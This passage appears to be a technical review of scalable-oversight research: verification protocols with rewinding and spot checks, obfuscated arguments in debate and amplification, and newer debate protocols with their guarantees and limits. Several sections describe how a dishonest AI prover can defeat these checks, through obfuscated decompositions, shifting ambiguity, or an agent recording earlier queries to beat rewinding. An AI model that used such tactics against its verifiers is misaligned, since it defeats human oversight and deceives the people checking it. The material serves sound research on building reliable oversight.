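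The table compares the protocols for robust computations with the one for low-degree oracles, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here n is the length of the input, ℓ the number of oracle calls, D the number of layers in the circuit, and d the number of levels of follow-up questions.

| Protocol | Oracle queries | Verifier's time | Secure against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues, checksums | d/ε | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | any prover |
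| Chen and colleagues, hash tree | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | provers that can't break the hash function |
| Chen and colleagues, low-degree oracle | 1 | n | provers that can't break the cryptography |
| Guan and colleagues, rewinding | 1/ε | 1/ε + n + length of output | any prover the verifier can fully restore |

The rewinding verifier usually also has to read the whole program once beforehand, but it can reuse that work for every later input.

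Rewinding can also save the prover time. Blockchains use proof systems in which the prover hashes its entire proof, and a cheating prover can retry in private until the random challenges suit it. Such systems therefore aim for about 128 bits of security. A model that the verifier rewinds gets only one attempt per run, and the verifier sees it, so 40 bits are enough. When Guan and colleagues adapted Flock, a state-of-the-art proof system of the kind blockchains use, to use rewinding instead of hashes, its prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast.

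### The experiment with handwritten digits

The test that gave a median of about 76 oracle queries used a judge from a 2018 experiment on debate. The judge is a small classifier that receives only six bright pixels from an image of a handwritten digit. On random sets of six pixels, it identifies the right digit 59.4% of the time. The oracle takes six pixels and a candidate digit, and returns whether the classifier would choose that digit. The computation queries the oracle on many random sets of pixels from one image and outputs whether more than half of the answers are yes.

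Guan and colleagues ran the protocol on 50 images, with between 2^8 and 2^26 oracle calls and a soundness error of 2^−40. Reversing the output would typically have required changing about 31% of the oracle's answers. At that level of robustness, about 77 spot checks are enough to reach this soundness error, however many calls the computation makes.

| Oracle calls | Median queries by the verifier | Time to run the computation directly | Verifier's time as a multiple of that |
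| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | 76 | 0.064 microseconds | 6,976 |
| 65,536 | 76 | 14.9 microseconds | 46 |
| 4,194,304 | 76 | 0.95 milliseconds | 1.17 |
| 16,777,216 | 78 | 3.83 milliseconds | 0.39 |
| 67,108,864 | 80 | 15.5 milliseconds | 0.12 |

At about seven million calls, checking became faster than running the computation directly. At the largest size, checking took an eighth as long. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation.

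These times understate the benefit for human oversight, because the classifier's answers were read from a precomputed table, at about a quarter of a nanosecond each. If a person took one minute per answer, 80 answers would take an hour and 20 minutes, while 67 million would take about 128 years of nonstop work. Checking would then be faster than redoing the computation, even if it made only a few hundred calls.

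The experiment is still a weak test of whether anyone needs the protocol. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier could have settled these majority votes alone, by sampling about as many sets of pixels and counting the answers. The prover is useful when a computation does something more complicated than counting the answers, or chooses later questions based on earlier answers, and this computation did neither. In the smallest version of the test, Guan and colleagues also selected images with a fairly clear majority.

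### What the guarantee depends on

Restoring a model's state erases its memory of earlier questions only if the verifier restores all the storage the model can use. Guan and colleagues stress that soundness fails otherwise. An AI agent that can write to a file, send a message or use the internet could record what the verifier has already asked. Even a clock could help it tell one question from the next. A regulator who queries a company's model over a network can't use this method without some assurance that the company restores the model, for example from trusted hardware. The protocol also doesn't account for the time it takes to restore a large model.

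The harder problem is knowing whether a real task is robust. In the experiment, Guan and colleagues worked out the robustness of each computation from all of its oracle answers, which a verifier who needs a prover's help can't do. If the verifier does 77 checks because it thinks a false output needs 31% of the answers to be wrong, but 1% is enough, a false output can pass 46% of the time. Chen and colleagues' open problems include determining which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

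Their suggestion of asking several people each question and taking the majority answer protects against honest mistakes, but not against a prover who puts all its lies in one place. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all of its 1,000 clauses are. One false answer in 1,000, or 0.1%, can hide a bad clause. If five people judge every clause, three false answers in 5,000, or 0.06%, can hide it. By the definition in the protocols, the computation has become less robust. Redundancy helps when it is in the support for the final conclusion, as when many separate studies support it.

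Human judges also pose a difficulty because the protocols assume an oracle that always gives the same answer to the same question. Suppose people disagree with their own earlier answers 1% of the time. Over 459 checks, an honest prover would then face at least one mismatch about 99% of the time, so a verifier who rejects at the first mismatch would reject nearly everything. The verifier could allow some mismatches if the computation is robust enough. If a false output requires 5% of the answers to be wrong, a verifier who makes 500 checks and rejects after more than 13 mismatches has less than a 1% chance of rejecting an honest prover and less than a 1% chance of accepting a false output.

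No number of checks will correct a judge who is consistently wrong, because the protocols establish only what the computation would output given the judge's answers.

The verifier also has to know which computation it is checking. All of these protocols start from a program that specifies which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. The verifier has this program but lacks the computing power to run it. When an AI model reads a company's records and reports which laws the company broke, there is no such program until someone breaks the task down. Chen and colleagues leave open whether a similar protocol could work for tasks that nobody knows how to break down.

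## Decompositions whose error nobody can locate

A person or AI system may break a task down badly or dishonestly. In debate, an opponent is supposed to expose this by following the faulty branch down to a subclaim that the judge can check, but the opponent must first know which branch is faulty. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often block this strategy with an obfuscated argument, a flawed decomposition in which no party can feasibly find the false subclaim, even if everyone knows there is one.

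### A number with no factors

Let N be a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large primes, and suppose a prover claims that N is prime. Any composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, which here is about 2^1024, so the prover claims that no number from 2 to √N divides N. The prover then repeatedly splits this range in half, and the claim about a range is true only if the claims about both halves are true. After about 1,024 rounds, each range contains a single number, and one division shows whether it divides N. The tree has about 10^308 leaves, and only the leaf for the smaller prime is false.

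Everyone can know that a decomposition has a false leaf without knowing which leaf it is. If N were prime, then for every a from 1 to N − 1, dividing a^(N−1) by N would leave a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 is not prime, but the remainder doesn't indicate that the factors are 7 and 13. A computer can do the same calculation for a 2,048-bit number in a fraction of a second.

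To win, the opponent has to identify the half that contains the factor in every round. An opponent who could do this reliably could factor N. The first round may be easy, because the primes in such numbers are usually about the same size, so the smaller one is near the top of the range. But the prover can choose dividing points that make the factor equally likely to be on either side. An opponent who has to guess will reach the false leaf less than once in 10^300 attempts. At any other leaf, the judge checks a true statement and the prover wins.

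The example assumes that factoring is hard, which is less certain than it used to be. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the factors of an 896-bit number, which Weis found with Claude in September. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the affected methods. If factoring turns out to be easy, the example will need a different hard problem.

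Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular argument would defeat a debate. The honest side can prove that its primality test works, and that proof is short enough for a judge to check in full.

### A recipe for any false claim

A second example needs no cryptography. Someone arguing for a false claim F can choose a statement A that nobody present can settle and that seems 50% likely, then claim both that A is true and that A implies F. Because F is false, the error is in the implication if A is true, and in A itself if it isn't.

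Each claim can be split again in the same way. To defend A, choose another unsettled statement B, and claim "B implies A" and "(B implies A) implies A". To defend "A implies F", do the same with a third statement, C. Exactly one of the four resulting claims is false:

| A | Other statement | The false claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| false | B is true | B implies A |
| false | B is false | (B implies A) implies A |
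| true | C is true | C implies (A implies F) |
| true | C is false | (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F) |

Each further level doubles the number of leaves, but only one is false. After 20 levels there are 1,048,576 leaves, and an honest opponent can say only that any given leaf has about a one in a million chance of being false.

The recipe is looser in ordinary language. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the main claim were true, has about a 50% chance of being true otherwise, and sounds like something an honest debater would say. The debater then argues for the subclaim, argues that it supports the main claim, and repeats the procedure on both arguments.

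Even the prime-counting example from the start can fail if the range is too large for anyone to count. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) considers debaters who can count small intervals exactly but can only estimate the counts for larger ones. Suppose it takes 20 halvings to reach an interval they can count. If the estimates are good, a prover who overstates the total by 16 can spread the excess so that only about 16 of the 1,048,576 small intervals have a wrong count. An opponent who guesses which half to pursue at each halving finds one of them about once in 65,000 attempts.

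### The physics debates

Barnes and her colleagues came across the problem at OpenAI while testing debate on people, in experiments that began in the second half of 2019. Debaters who knew physics well stood in for powerful AI systems and argued before judges who knew little physics. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one.

The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because the ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same amount. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. They later accepted only judges who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

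Free-text debates didn't work reliably, even with able judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters pretended not to understand questions, asked their own, and steered the discussion away from their weak points. The researchers therefore made debaters state a few short claims per round and then continue with one disputed claim. They also deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing which claim to pursue, since a debater who knew of a real mistake could expect to recover the lost points.

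Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity. One argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. The remaining ice does displace more than it did before, but the ice and air together don't. The debater could switch between these two meanings of "the iceberg" depending on which step the opponent challenged.

The remedy was cross-examination. When a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which step is under attack, so it can't choose the meaning that avoids the attack. If it answers "only the ice", the opponent attacks the inference that the water spills over, and if it answers "the ice and the air", the opponent attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower. If several copies give different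 answers, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. Guan and colleagues' rewinding protocol uses the same idea. In debates between people, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer in place of the copy.

But cross-examination only catches debaters who change their story. A debater with an obfuscated argument can answer every question consistently, because they don't know where the mistake is either.

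Barnes encountered this problem while arguing both sides of a question about two pipes that squirt water. She was confident that without friction both jets must reach equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. In the dishonest role, she used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one jet reaches farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the flaw.

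### The same complaint against a sound argument

An honest debater in this position can only say, "One of these steps is wrong, but I don't know which," and a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. Checking a few steps hardly helps the judge tell the two cases apart. Suppose an argument has a million steps, and the judge thinks it is equally likely to be sound or to contain one error. If the judge checks 1,000 random steps and finds them all correct, the probability that the argument is sound rises from 50% to only 50.03%.

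The judge can't distrust an argument just because it is long and every step matters, since honest arguments can look like that too. Barnes and Christiano drew partial trees for two honest physics arguments, and each had around 30 nodes with less than half of the tree expanded. The debaters' probabilities for the leaves differed by at most about four percentage points, so a judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a leaf to side with the honest debater.

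An expert may still suspect that an argument is flawed. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said that some of the mechanics arguments looked suspicious to her because an argument from energy would usually be simpler, but that she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like in quantum physics. The debaters could argue about whether an argument is suspicious, but the expert's suspicion may come from experience with many similar problems, which debate is bad at checking.

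Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if, were it wrong, a random search would find a flaw. The argument must therefore be either small or robust enough that only many errors could make it wrong. They now expect debate between realistic debaters to check arguments only slightly longer than the debaters could write out in full. Earlier theorems had suggested that debate could check arguments exponentially longer than anyone could write down, but they assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

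The experimental evidence for this is limited. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying, but Barnes told Filan that they hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" this. They had written some of these arguments and judged by eye how hard the flaws would be to find. The factoring example establishes that obfuscated arguments exist, and the physics debates suggest that people can produce them without cryptography. Neither shows how common they would be in debates between AI systems.

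### Why amplification inherits the problem

Iterated amplification can go wrong in the same way, even though it has no dishonest debater. In the discussion under Barnes and Christiano's post, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer.

Suppose a person wants to know whether N has a factor, and asks one copy of a model about the lower half of the range of possible factors and another copy about the upper half. Each copy splits its question the same way, and so on, until each question covers only a short interval. "No" is the right answer for almost every short interval, so a model that can't factor N will learn to give it. Together, these answers imply that N has no factor, and training then teaches the model to repeat that conclusion.

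A decomposition can have plausible answers at every node whether its conclusion is true or false, and we can't always tell which without expanding the entire tree. This problem may be worse for amplification than for debate, because in amplification nobody has the job of objecting.

### Formal and empirical arguments

A verifier can avoid the problem by requiring a complete formal proof. If someone objects that some step is wrong, a kernel can check them all. A prover who claims that N is prime can't supply the tree of 10^308 leaves, so the verifier rejects the claim. The true claim, that N is composite, needs only a short calculation. However, the verifier also rejects true theorems whose proofs are too long to write out.

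Informal proofs don't have this protection, and Barnes and Christiano note that mathematicians have believed some incorrect ones for years.

In empirical fields, the same policy would reject nearly everything. Nobody can write out a long empirical argument in full, because there is always another instrument or assumption to check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) adds a difficulty specific to AI. A model may have learned shortcuts that answer a question in a few steps, while an argument that people can judge might be as long as all its training data, too long for even an honest model to write out.

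Redundant evidence makes the problem much smaller, because random checks can find an error without anyone knowing where to look. Obfuscation is therefore likely to be worst in long empirical arguments where each step depends on the one before, such as a forecast of a complicated plan's effects.

### Planted questions

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* also explores a way to expose a prover who claims to know more than they do. The opponent makes up a question that resembles the prover's subclaims and secretly knows its answer, called a trapdoor. In the factoring example, the opponent multiplies two primes of its own and asks a fresh copy of the prover whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. If the copy wrongly says no, the opponent reveals the primes and wins.

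This requires that the opponent can create such questions and that the prover can't tell them from real ones, and either condition can fail. For example, a puzzle might ask for a number that, when hashed together with a given text, produces a fixed output such as all zeros. It is hard to produce even one such puzzle with a known solution, so the opponent has nothing to plant. If the required output can vary, the opponent can easily plant a puzzle by choosing the number first and then computing the output.

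A commenter pointed out that the prover could answer "I don't know". That would count against the prover only if the planted question were about as hard as the real one. Someone replied that nobody knew how to state this condition usefully or make the protocol work.

### Barnes's assessment in 2025

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, June 2025) announced a new protocol designed in response to the problem. The protocol does not cover arguments that depend too delicately on their subclaims. Barnes replied that the technical work impressed her but shouldn't be "a substantial update" about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods based on recursive decomposition.

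She had always thought the difficulty was completeness. A judge can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but this also rejects sound arguments, and the original task was to tell the two apart. She didn't think the new protocol solved the examples in the 2020 post. This seems right, since rejecting delicate arguments doesn't show which of them are sound.

Barnes saw two grounds for hope. The first was that obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for most claims or because the honest side usually has a compact argument that can survive some errors. She thought her own honest debaters might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence. The second was that someone might design a protocol that detects when debaters could tell which branch contains a flaw. For example, mathematicians can often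 see quickly whether a proposed lemma is correct, even though they can't see which interval contains a factor of N.

Irving agreed. He added that later experiments on scalable oversight had lacked the statistical power to detect the problem, and that he hoped to see more debates with human participants and more datasets that test for obfuscated arguments. Barnes wanted those experiments to use well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate. She also thought researchers should ask whether the judges reach the right answer very reliably, instead of whether they beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

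## Debate protocols and the arguments they accept

When an argument is flawed, the opponent in a debate can look for the flaw, estimate how likely each part is to contain it, or pick a part at random and have it checked. Since 2018, theorists have proved guarantees for four debate protocols, which differ in what the opponent must do and in the kinds of argument an honest debater can win with. Below, Alice answers a question and defends her answer, and Bob is her opponent.

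### Debate between perfect players

In the original 2018 protocol, Alice gives an answer, Bob disputes it, and they take turns making short statements until a judge can tell who is right. Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with a modest amount of time can get the right answer to any question in PSPACE. A single prover can cover the same questions, as Shamir proved, but only by turning them into polynomials.

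Debate can check a claim without polynomials. In the earlier example, the question is whether the first player can force a win in a board game that ends after 60 turns. Alice says yes, Bob says no, and they play the game, with Alice moving first. If Alice is right, she can win whatever Bob does, and if she is wrong, Bob can always stop her. The judge only has to check that the moves were legal and see who won. Every question in PSPACE has an equivalent game of this kind. The method also relativises, because the rules can let a person give the final verdict.

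The theorem's weakness is that it assumes perfect play. With 30 legal moves at each of the 60 turns, the game can go in more than 10^88 ways, and the theorem assumes the honest debater can search all of them.

By contrast, the judge needs to read only about log n bits, where n is the length of the input, for any question that debate can settle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved this in *Debate is efficient with your time* by applying the method from the earlier circuit example to the judge's own calculation.

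Suppose Alice claims that all 1,048,576 entries in a list are correct, and each entry is one bit. Bob gives the position of a bad entry in 20 bits, and the judge reads those and the entry itself, for a total of 21 bits. No protocol can do this with 20 bits, because a judge who reads 20 bits, choosing each after seeing the last, can consult at most 1,048,575 different positions across all possible runs, so at least one entry would never be checked. The aggregation rule is AND, so a single error overturns the claim, but the judge needs to read only 21 bits because Bob knows where the error is.

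The 2018 paper also included the experiment with handwritten digits from which Guan and colleagues took their classifier. Two debaters saw a whole image and each named a different digit, one of them correct. They took turns revealing bright pixels to the classifier, which acted as the judge. With six pixels, the classifier's accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were random and 88.9% when the debaters chose them. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of debate, because the judge chose among ten digits without a debate but only between two with one. The debaters were search programs that planned their moves ahead, so the experiment gives no evidence about whether training makes AI models argue honestly.

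### Writing out the whole argument

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced doubly-efficient debate, in which both the judge and the honest debater have realistic workloads. The basic version has three steps:

1. Alice writes out a complete argument in steps that a person could judge. Where a step needs a person's judgement, she predicts it.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
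3. The judge checks that step, asking a person at most one question. Bob wins if the step is wrong, and Alice wins if it is right.

If the argument has T steps, the honest debater's work is on the order of T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Alice can't obfuscate, because she must write everything down and Bob can check it line by line.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* illustrates the need for such an opponent with Robert Moses, an unelected New York official. He drafted laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power, and the legislators who passed them didn't notice. The post suggests that a second drafter with equal legal skill and opposite interests could point to those phrases, so nobody else would have to read the whole law as carefully.

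Training needs human answers only for the steps Bob disputes, since the debaters otherwise rely on their predictions of what people would say. After training, the models still debate, but without consulting a person. Users trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

Alice can also propose her own method by writing a plan and a justification for it. The full argument then covers checking the justification and carrying out the plan. But in every case she has to write the argument out in full, and some arguments are too long for that.

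### When people give different answers

People would disagree about the answers to many steps. In one of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' examples, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn, and plans to combine the existing studies, leaving out any with clear methodological flaws. If three quarters of reviewers would call a study flawed, the protocol treats the answer as a random draw that comes out "flawed" 75% of the time, so the plan's outcome is random too. Alice claims that the probability of a "yes" outcome is at least 2/3. If she is wrong, it is below 1/3.

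For each step of the plan, the debaters do the following:

1. Alice states the probability of a "yes", say 0.75.
2. Alice and Bob each pick a number between 0 and 1 without knowing the other's. They add the two and drop any whole part, so 0.63 and 0.81 give 0.44.
3. If the result is no greater than Alice's probability, the answer to the step is "yes". Here it is, because 0.44 is less than 0.75.
4. Bob may stop the debate and dispute Alice's probability. The judge then puts the same question to many people. Alice wins if the share who say "yes" is close enough to her figure, and Bob wins otherwise.

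If Bob never objects, the answer to the last step decides the debate. Neither debater can steer the answers in step 2, because if either picks at random, the result is random whatever the other picks.

How close is close enough depends on how far small errors can spread. A plan is K-Lipschitz if changing the probability of every answer by at most ε changes the probability of the final outcome by less than Kε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast averages with parity, which is whether the number of "yes" answers is odd:

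- **Average.** The plan asks one person, chosen at random from a population, and reports the answer. If every probability is off by 1%, the outcome is off by at most 1%, so K is about 1.
- **Parity.** The plan asks 100 people and reports whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. If all the answers were certain and each now has a 1% chance of changing, the result changes 43% of the time. For very small errors, the change is about 100 times the error, so K is about 100.
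- **AND.** The plan reports "yes" only if all of 100 judgements are "yes". If each was certain and now has a 1% chance of being "no", the probability of "yes" falls from 100% to 37%. Here too, K is about 100.

To settle a disputed step, the judge has to ask the question 192d² ln 100 times, where d is 150K, rounded up. This gives an estimate within 1/(8d) of the true share with 98% confidence. The proof uses a loose bound, and Hoeffding's bound gives the same confidence with a sixth as many answers:

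| K | Answers per disputed step, as in the proof | Using Hoeffding's bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 million | 3.3 million |
| 10 | 2 billion | 330 million |
| 100 | 200 billion | 33 billion |

In the theorem, this number of answers counts as constant because it doesn't grow with the length of the argument when K stays the same. But it is far too many to ask of real people, even at K = 1. The number is this large mostly because of the factor of 150, which keeps the total effect of Alice's errors below 1/150. Allowing an effect of 1/10 instead would cut the 3.3 million answers to about 15,000, but the proof would then guarantee the honest side a win in only slightly more than half of the debates.

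With the original constants, the honest side wins at least 60% of debates, so a majority vote needs about 130 debates to be right 99% of the time. Human effort grows with K², so Brown-Cohen and colleagues promise savings only when K is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps, which excludes arguments in which every step is essential.

A proof kernel has checked this theorem. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* proves in Lean that the protocol gives the right answer and limits the number of questions each party asks. Its constants differ from the paper's, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust the Lean ones if in doubt. The Lean proof can't settle whether people's answers behave like independent draws with fixed probabilities, which is an empirical question.

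### Estimating where the flaw is

Brown-Cohen and Irving announced prover-estimator debate in June 2025. It lets Alice split claims into subclaims again instead of writing out the whole argument. Bob only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, not find a flaw. The rules below are from Brown-Cohen and colleagues' corrected version of July 2026, where d is the number of levels and ρ is the maximum sensitivity allowed for Alice's arguments.

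1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is "yes". The protocol draws "yes" or "no" with Bob's probability and pays Alice 1/ρ^(d+1) if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims. The protocol draws one combination and applies the aggregation rule, which gives 1 for true or 0 for false.
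4. If Alice said "too low", she receives this result minus Bob's earlier probability, multiplied by a weight. If she said "too high", she receives the opposite amount, and "about right" pays nothing.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with Bob's probability for it. At a leaf, a person's answer replaces the draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The weight is 1/ρ^d at the first split and grows by a factor of ρ at each level, reaching 1 at the leaf.

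Suppose a claim holds if at least two of three studies are sound, and all three are sound. Overturning the claim takes two errors, so ρ is 1.5. With one level of splitting, the opening payment is 4/9, the weight at the split is 2/3, and the weight at the leaf is 1. If Bob is honest, he gives 100% throughout, and Alice receives 0.444.

A dishonest Bob might give the main claim a probability of only 40%, which lowers Alice's average opening payment to 0.178. She replies "too low". If Bob then tells the truth about the studies, the rule gives 1, and she receives 2/3 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.4. He can instead stay consistent by claiming a 60% chance that two of the three studies, picked at random, are unsound. Alice then gains nothing on average at the split, but each study has a probability of only 60%. She picks one, says "too low" again, and receives 0.4 when the judge finds it sound. In both cases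 she ends up with 0.578, more than an honest Bob would have paid her.

### Why honest uncertainty beats obfuscation

Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into ten subclaims joined by AND. One is false, but nobody knows which. In earlier recursive debates, Bob had to choose one and usually chose wrongly. In this protocol, he gives the main claim a probability of 0% and says that exactly one subclaim is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. These probabilities are consistent, so Alice earns nothing at the split.

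Each subclaim now has a probability of 90%. If Alice picks one and says "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. "Too high" also averages zero. To profit on average, she would need information about the flaw's location that Bob's probabilities left out.

Bob can play the same way against a true argument. If all ten subclaims are true, Alice's "too low" earns her 0.1 every time. With the protocol set for ρ = 1.5, that is much less than the 0.444 she could expect with a sturdier argument. With ρ = 10, she would do well enough, but the opening reward would be only 1/100. In general, an honest Alice can expect at least 1/ρ^(d+1), while one who always lies can get barely more than zero. If ρ is large, this difference is small, and training has to run many debates to detect it.

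The corrected paper states this requirement as ρ-stability, which limits a claim's uncertainty to ρ times the greatest uncertainty of any subclaim, even if the errors occur together. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the smallest ρ for which this holds equals the fractional block sensitivity. An honest Alice needs a stable argument to win, but Bob can defend against false claims without one.

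The proof that Bob can always find good enough probabilities starts with equal probabilities for all combinations of answers. Whenever Alice could profit from a pattern in Bob's errors, it adjusts his estimates to remove the pattern. After a limited number of adjustments, no such pattern is left. The resulting strategy isn't much more complicated than Alice's, but the procedure needs the correct answers, so nobody can run it. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but training has to find it.

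The size of Bob's strategy also grows with the number of subclaims q, by a factor of about q × 2^(3q), because he has to give a probability for every combination of answers. That factor is 1,536 for three subclaims and about 11 billion for ten, so a vote among 99 papers is infeasible.

The guarantee holds only on average over the questions used in training. If an honest Alice knows the answers and has stable arguments for nearly all questions, then training that reaches equilibrium makes her answer nearly all of them correctly. She could still be wrong about a rare and important one. In the proof, Alice commits to a strategy before Bob chooses his, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

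### The error in the first version

In the 2025 version, Bob gave the probability of each subclaim conditional on the answers to earlier ones, and the definition of stability used these conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found that this made the main theorem wrong. They fixed the theorem by using each subclaim's overall probability instead, and became co-authors.

The two kinds of probability can be very different. If Bob says that exactly one of ten subclaims is false, the last one has a 10% chance of being false, but that chance rises to 100% if the first nine are true.

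The change also makes redundant evidence less useful. In their 2025 post, Brown-Cohen and Irving called an argument stable if Bob, when 90% sure of each subclaim, should be, say, 95% sure of the main claim. They said that enough independent evidence would make such arguments possible, using a majority-vote construction that goes back to John von Neumann.

Under the corrected definition, Bob's errors may coincide, so redundancy can slow the growth of doubt up the tree but can't make it shrink. If five people each have a 10% chance of being wrong, their majority may be wrong up to 16.7% of the time, as in the earlier example of shared errors. This corresponds to ρ = 5/3, and ρ is never below 1 for a claim that can be overturned.

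Barnes had read the 2025 definition as excluding any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that depends on every step. The corrected theorem does allow these arguments, but only with a ρ as large as the number of essential parts.

### Sampling by sensitivity

The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 dispenses with Bob's probabilities:

1. Alice answers the question, splits it into subclaims and answers those too. Her answers must lead to her main answer under the agreed aggregation rule.
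2. Bob calculates the fractional block sensitivity of the split. If it is above the limit ρ, Alice loses at once.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using the weights from the dual linear program, and the debate continues on that subclaim.
4. At a leaf, Alice wins if her answer matches the human judge's.

If Alice's answer is wrong, Bob follows the error with probability at least 1/ρ at each level under these weights, so Alice loses a debate of d levels with probability at least 1/ρ^d. If there are three levels, each with the earlier vote of 66 to 33, ρ is just under 4, and a false claim is caught in one debate with probability at least 1/64. The chance of missing it in n debates is at most (63/64)^n, which falls below 5% at n = 191.

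| Levels | Leaves at width 99 | Debates for a 95% chance of detection, ρ = 4 | The same for AND, ρ = 99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99 | 11 | 296 |
| 2 | 9,801 | 47 | 29,360 |
| 3 | 970,299 | 191 | 2.9 million |
| 6 | 941 billion | 12,270 | 2.8 trillion |

Each debate requires one human judgement, so 191 judgements replace 970,299. Under AND, the protocol saves no judgements. Random choices often select the same leaf twice, so checking every leaf once would take fewer judgements.

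The debaters save work too. Alice answers 99 subclaims at each of three levels, or 297 per debate. Over 191 debates that makes 56,727, about a seventeenth of the tree's 970,299 leaves. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgement for the same tree, but the debaters would have to work through every leaf.

This protocol's guarantee is stronger than that of prover-estimator debate, because it holds for each question instead of on average. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does.

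Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgement only by asking questions. Suppose every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and every leaf contains a different question. Then for any checker who checks m leaves, there is a set of leaves that would overturn the conclusion but that the checker visits with probability at most m/ρ^d, so a liar can hide all the errors there.

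A checker therefore needs at least 0.9ρ^d questions to be right 95% of the time, or 58 for ρ = 4 and three levels. For the tree of ANDs, the minimum is about 873,000 questions, so the poor result for AND isn't specific to this protocol. The bound counts Bob's questions as well as the judge's, so it doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, where Bob already knows the answers or can predict them.

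These figures hold only if the judge never makes a mistake at a leaf. If the judge is wrong 1% of the time, at random, a single loss doesn't prove that Alice lied, just as a single mismatch didn't in the spot checks. With three levels, an honest Alice loses about 1% of debates, while a liar loses about 2.5%. Telling these rates apart with 95% confidence takes about 760 debates. With six levels, it takes about 1.9 million, compared with 12,270 for a judge who makes no mistakes. Deep trees therefore need very reliable judges as well as a low ρ.

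### True arguments that lose

Suppose a DNA sample is good evidence only if nobody tampered with it at any of ten handovers, and nobody did. The argument that the sample is good evidence is correct, but it has ten essential steps, so ρ is 10. If the limit on ρ is 4, Alice loses as soon as she presents the argument, even if Bob also knows that every handover was sound.

A limit on sensitivity needs a limit on depth as well, because sensitivities multiply when Alice splits an argument in stages. For example, she could arrange a chain of 1,048,576 essential steps into ten levels, with four subclaims at each split. Every split would meet a sensitivity limit of 4, but the chance of catching a false step in one debate would be only about one in a million.

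As with the theorem that had two long proofs, a second sample that also passed through ten handovers would leave ρ at 10. One with only three handovers would lower ρ to 3, because Bob could concentrate on those three. So under these protocols, a shorter route to the conclusion is more useful than another long one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that important claims might divide into two kinds. Mathematical claims depend on every step being correct, and debaters could prove them in Lean. Scientific claims rest on a lot of noisy evidence, so prover-estimator debate could handle them.

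Long chains of human judgements fit neither half of this plan, because they are too fuzzy for a proof assistant and too sensitive for debate by estimates or sampling. For example, the claim that the law Robert Moses might have drafted gives nobody improper power is true only if every clause is harmless, so if the law has 500 clauses, ρ is 500. Doubly-efficient debate can still handle this claim, but only if Bob can read the whole law and recognise the dangerous phrase. Nobody yet knows how many of the questions that matter for overseeing AI have a short or redundant argument.

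### An honest opponent of equal ability

The most common objection to debate is that it relies on an honest opponent who is as capable as the liar. Bob might miss the flaw in Alice's argument if he is less capable than she is, or notice it and keep quiet if he is dishonest.

A commenter on the 2025 post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is but Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory treats the two as sharing the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. If Bob can also see Alice's thoughts or context, Irving thinks she shouldn't be able to hide things from him. He agreed that this fails if Alice is a stronger or very different model.

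The protocol by Li and colleagues largely avoids this difficulty. Its guarantee against false claims holds however capable Alice is, and Bob only needs to calculate the weights and choose at random. A trusted program could do this for simple aggregation rules. However, someone still has to confirm that Alice's subclaims settle the main claim, and a much stronger Alice might propose a split that only looks valid. The method by Chen and colleagues needs no opponent, but it requires a program for the whole task in advance.

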